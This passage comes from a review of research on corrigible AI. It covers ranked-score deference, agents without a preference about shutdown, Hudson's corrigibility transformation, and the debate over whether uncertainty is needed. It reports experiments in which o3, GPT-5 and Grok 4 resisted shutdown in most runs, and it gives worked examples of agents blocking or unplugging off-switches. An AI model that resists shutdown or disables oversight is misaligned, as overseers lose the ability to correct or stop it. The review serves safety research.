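The agent maximises a weighted sum of scores, with weights chosen so that gains on lower-priority scores can't make up for losing on deference. For example, the weights could be 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, with a task reward between −1 and 1. Waiting instead of acting then gains 20 on deference, while acting could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 on truthfulness, impact and the task. The agent therefore waits even if it is certain that its plan is good and thinks the person will wrongly refuse.

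Nayebi proves that, in a single round, a machine following the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact, and only then pursues the task. This holds even when the machine has private information, which made deference fail in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game.

A second theorem allows for errors. Suppose the agent's learned total score is off by at most e, and its planner falls short of the best possible score by at most d. The chance that the agent acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most C(d + 4e), where C depends on the weights. With the weights above and a smallest possible impact penalty of one half, C is 3.2, so if d and e are both 0.01, the limit is 16%. This guarantee is weak, because errors of 0.01 are quite small when waiting alone is worth 20.

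The theorem for many rounds is weaker still. Its conditions can hold only if the agent values a reward one round later at less than a ninth of an immediate one. With discounting this steep, the upper limit on the failure probability over ten rounds multiplies the error by more than 400 million, so it is useful only if the error is almost zero. Assuming no failures of the kinds above, a separate result shows only that the chance of completely losing control over ten rounds is at most about 95%. Better proofs may be possible, and weak limits don't mean that the design fails, but the mathematics doesn't yet justify relying on the design for agents that plan far ahead.

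The main practical objection to an agent that always waits is that it will ask many useless questions. It also depends on someone answering them well. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. The proof that this design avoids such harm assumes that people stop the agent whenever their information favours stopping, and that shutting it down at once would do no harm on average. If the agent's belief has collapsed, it will propose the +10/−50 plan with complete confidence, and a tired overseer may approve it. One reply is that the overseer at least has the chance to refuse. To reduce the number of questions, a designer could also let the agent propose a whole plan at once instead of each step.

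In the 2025 version, Nayebi calls the framework implementable and suggests how to build each score for a language model, for example by using the probability of a stop token to measure deference. Nayebi is more cautious in the February 2026 version, writing that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs". Neither version reports an experiment.

### Having no preference about shutdown

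The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about why useful agents might resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains it using an agent that can block a shutdown button, press it or leave it alone. An agent that satisfies several standard conditions on rational choice will block the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

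Thornley's proposed solution is an agent with incomplete preferences. It prefers some outcomes to others when they involve running for the same length of time, but has no preference between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one. This lack of preference differs from indifference. If an agent is indifferent between shutting down at noon and running until evening, adding a small bonus to the evening option will make it choose that option, whereas an agent that lacks a preference might still shut down at noon.

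In a later version, the agent chooses as if it couldn't affect how long it will run. Suppose an agent has an even chance of being shut down at noon, and its work is worth 40 by noon or 100 by evening. It could first block the shutdown button, which lowers both values by 5 but cuts the chance of a noon shutdown to 10%. An ordinary agent compares 70 for working with 89 for blocking, so it blocks. Thornley's agent uses the original even chance for both actions, so it compares 70 with 65 and leaves the button alone.

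In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that such an agent can give far too much weight to unlikely events. Suppose a third action is worth 30 if the agent stops at noon and 500 if it runs until evening, but makes running until evening only 1% likely. The action's expected value is 34.7. Thornley's agent treats the two outcomes as equally likely, values the action at 265 and chooses it.

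This is a serious problem for actions that strongly affect how long the agent runs. When no available action affects its running time and the agent uses the right probabilities, its calculation is the same as an ordinary one. The design may therefore suit routine tasks better than tasks in which the agent's choices often determine when it stops.

Thorstad objects more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance too much, and that the evidence for the problem is too thin to show whether the loss is worthwhile. In the most comprehensive test so far, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they would be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. Researchers at Google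 DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

These models are no longer the most capable, and none of the tasks involved serious harm. Clear instructions are still an obvious first measure because they take almost no computation, but they are fragile. Benavoli and colleagues note that in the same study, most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, than when it was in the user's message.

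### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused the update

Hudson's own design makes an agent accept changes to its goal, including shutdown, without using uncertainty. It starts with any ordinary goal and changes the reward as follows:

1. Give the agent an option to refuse updates at no cost whenever it acts.
2. For each action, estimate how well the original goal would turn out if the agent refused updates.
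3. Use that estimate as the reward for the action, whether or not the agent actually refuses.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.
5. Have the agent maximise only this immediate reward. The estimate already includes the long-term results of the action.

Suppose an agent's work is worth 100 under its original goal, and unplugging the off switch first would lower this to 90. A small bonus of 1 gives these rewards:

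| Action | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 100 | 101 |
| Unplug the switch, then work | 90 | 91 |

The agent works and accepts updates. Unplugging the switch brings no benefit because the estimate already assumes that no update will interrupt the work.

Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross a square that sent a legitimate shutdown signal 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of cases in one version of the world and 92% in another. Agents with the ordinary reward, or an added reward for shutting down, did so less than 10% of the time. An agent with no option to refuse avoided the signal in 63% and 80% of runs by pressing a button that disabled the square.

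In the second world, agents picked fruit and could receive an update to avoid unripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted an update in 95% to 98% of runs. An agent given a large reward for accepting updates did nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, but its rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. It also tended to ignore ripe fruit and look for fruit that would trigger an update.

Because the same estimate determines the reward for accepting and for refusing, accepting always earns more by the size of the bonus, even if the estimate is wrong. An agent that has become certain of a mistaken objective would still accept an update. But an agent that overestimates the value of unplugging the switch by more than 10 will unplug it. Hudson advises attaching a penalty to interfering with update signals, since the design doesn't strictly discourage interference that carries no penalty.

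A more basic objection is that an agent can accept correction without deferring. If the transformed agent is sure that the +10/−50 plan is harmless, it will carry out the plan without asking and stop only when someone intervenes. Hudson acknowledges that permanent damage may happen before the update. The transformation therefore works best with a rule requiring approval for irreversible actions.

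### Whether uncertainty is still needed

Benavoli and colleagues argue that uncertainty is still needed, because without it a machine won't always defer to a person who makes mistakes. This seems to conflict with Nayebi's result, but the two machines have different objectives. Benavoli and colleagues' machine maximises only the person's utility, so if it is certain of that utility, her mistakes can only lower what it maximises. Nayebi's machine also earns a score for waiting, which her mistakes don't reduce.

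Their paper also considers preferences that don't fit a single scale. Suppose one option scores 9.1 and 8.9 on two things a person cares about, and another scores 9.5 and 3.1. She may be unable to say which is better. Developers usually collect preference data by making people pick one option, so she might choose differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine will then mistake her for someone who makes errors, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would prevent those apparent errors.

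For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues also use a ranking. In their model, a person's preference about shutdown depends on what she has just said, so if she says "shut down", she prefers the machine to stop. They give this instruction absolute priority over task reward, because a large enough task reward would outweigh any fixed bonus for obeying. Nayebi gets a similar result with finite weights by limiting the size of the task reward.

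Rules of this kind can make a machine stop, but they don't help it identify which plans are likely to be harmful. A machine that remains uncertain about its objective can decide which proposals need a person's attention and describe what it is unsure about. If people have little time for review, this could matter as much as the rule that makes the machine wait. A sensible design would therefore use uncertainty to decide when to ask about ordinary actions, and a separate rule to make the machine stop when asked and seek approval for irreversible actions.

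| Design | Computation needed | If uncertainty collapses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistanceZero | Heavy training, little per move | May build the wrong thing and miss corrections | Simulations and a human study in Minecraft |
| One-round assistance | Grows with goals × human moves × robot moves | Can't recognise a signal for a deleted goal | Proofs and a two-goal block game |
| Ensembles | Several models, or several heads on one model | Has no reason to ask | Reduce exploitation of reward errors but share blind spots |
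| Gaussian-process reward models | Low for small data sets, rising steeply | Have no reason to ask | Proofs and small simulations |
| Merged objectives, cheap questions and stop triggers | Low once the groups are known | Relies on objections and checks for irreversible actions | Worked examples only |
| Ranked scores | Five scores to learn and calculate | Still waits, but proposes worse plans | Strong proof for one round, weak ones for many |
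| Incomplete preferences | Values for each possible running time | Still has no reason to resist shutdown, but pursues the wrong goal until then | Theoretical arguments, with an unresolved objection about unlikely events |
| Corrigibility transformation | One extra value estimate | Still accepts updates, but may do harm first | Proofs and two grid worlds |
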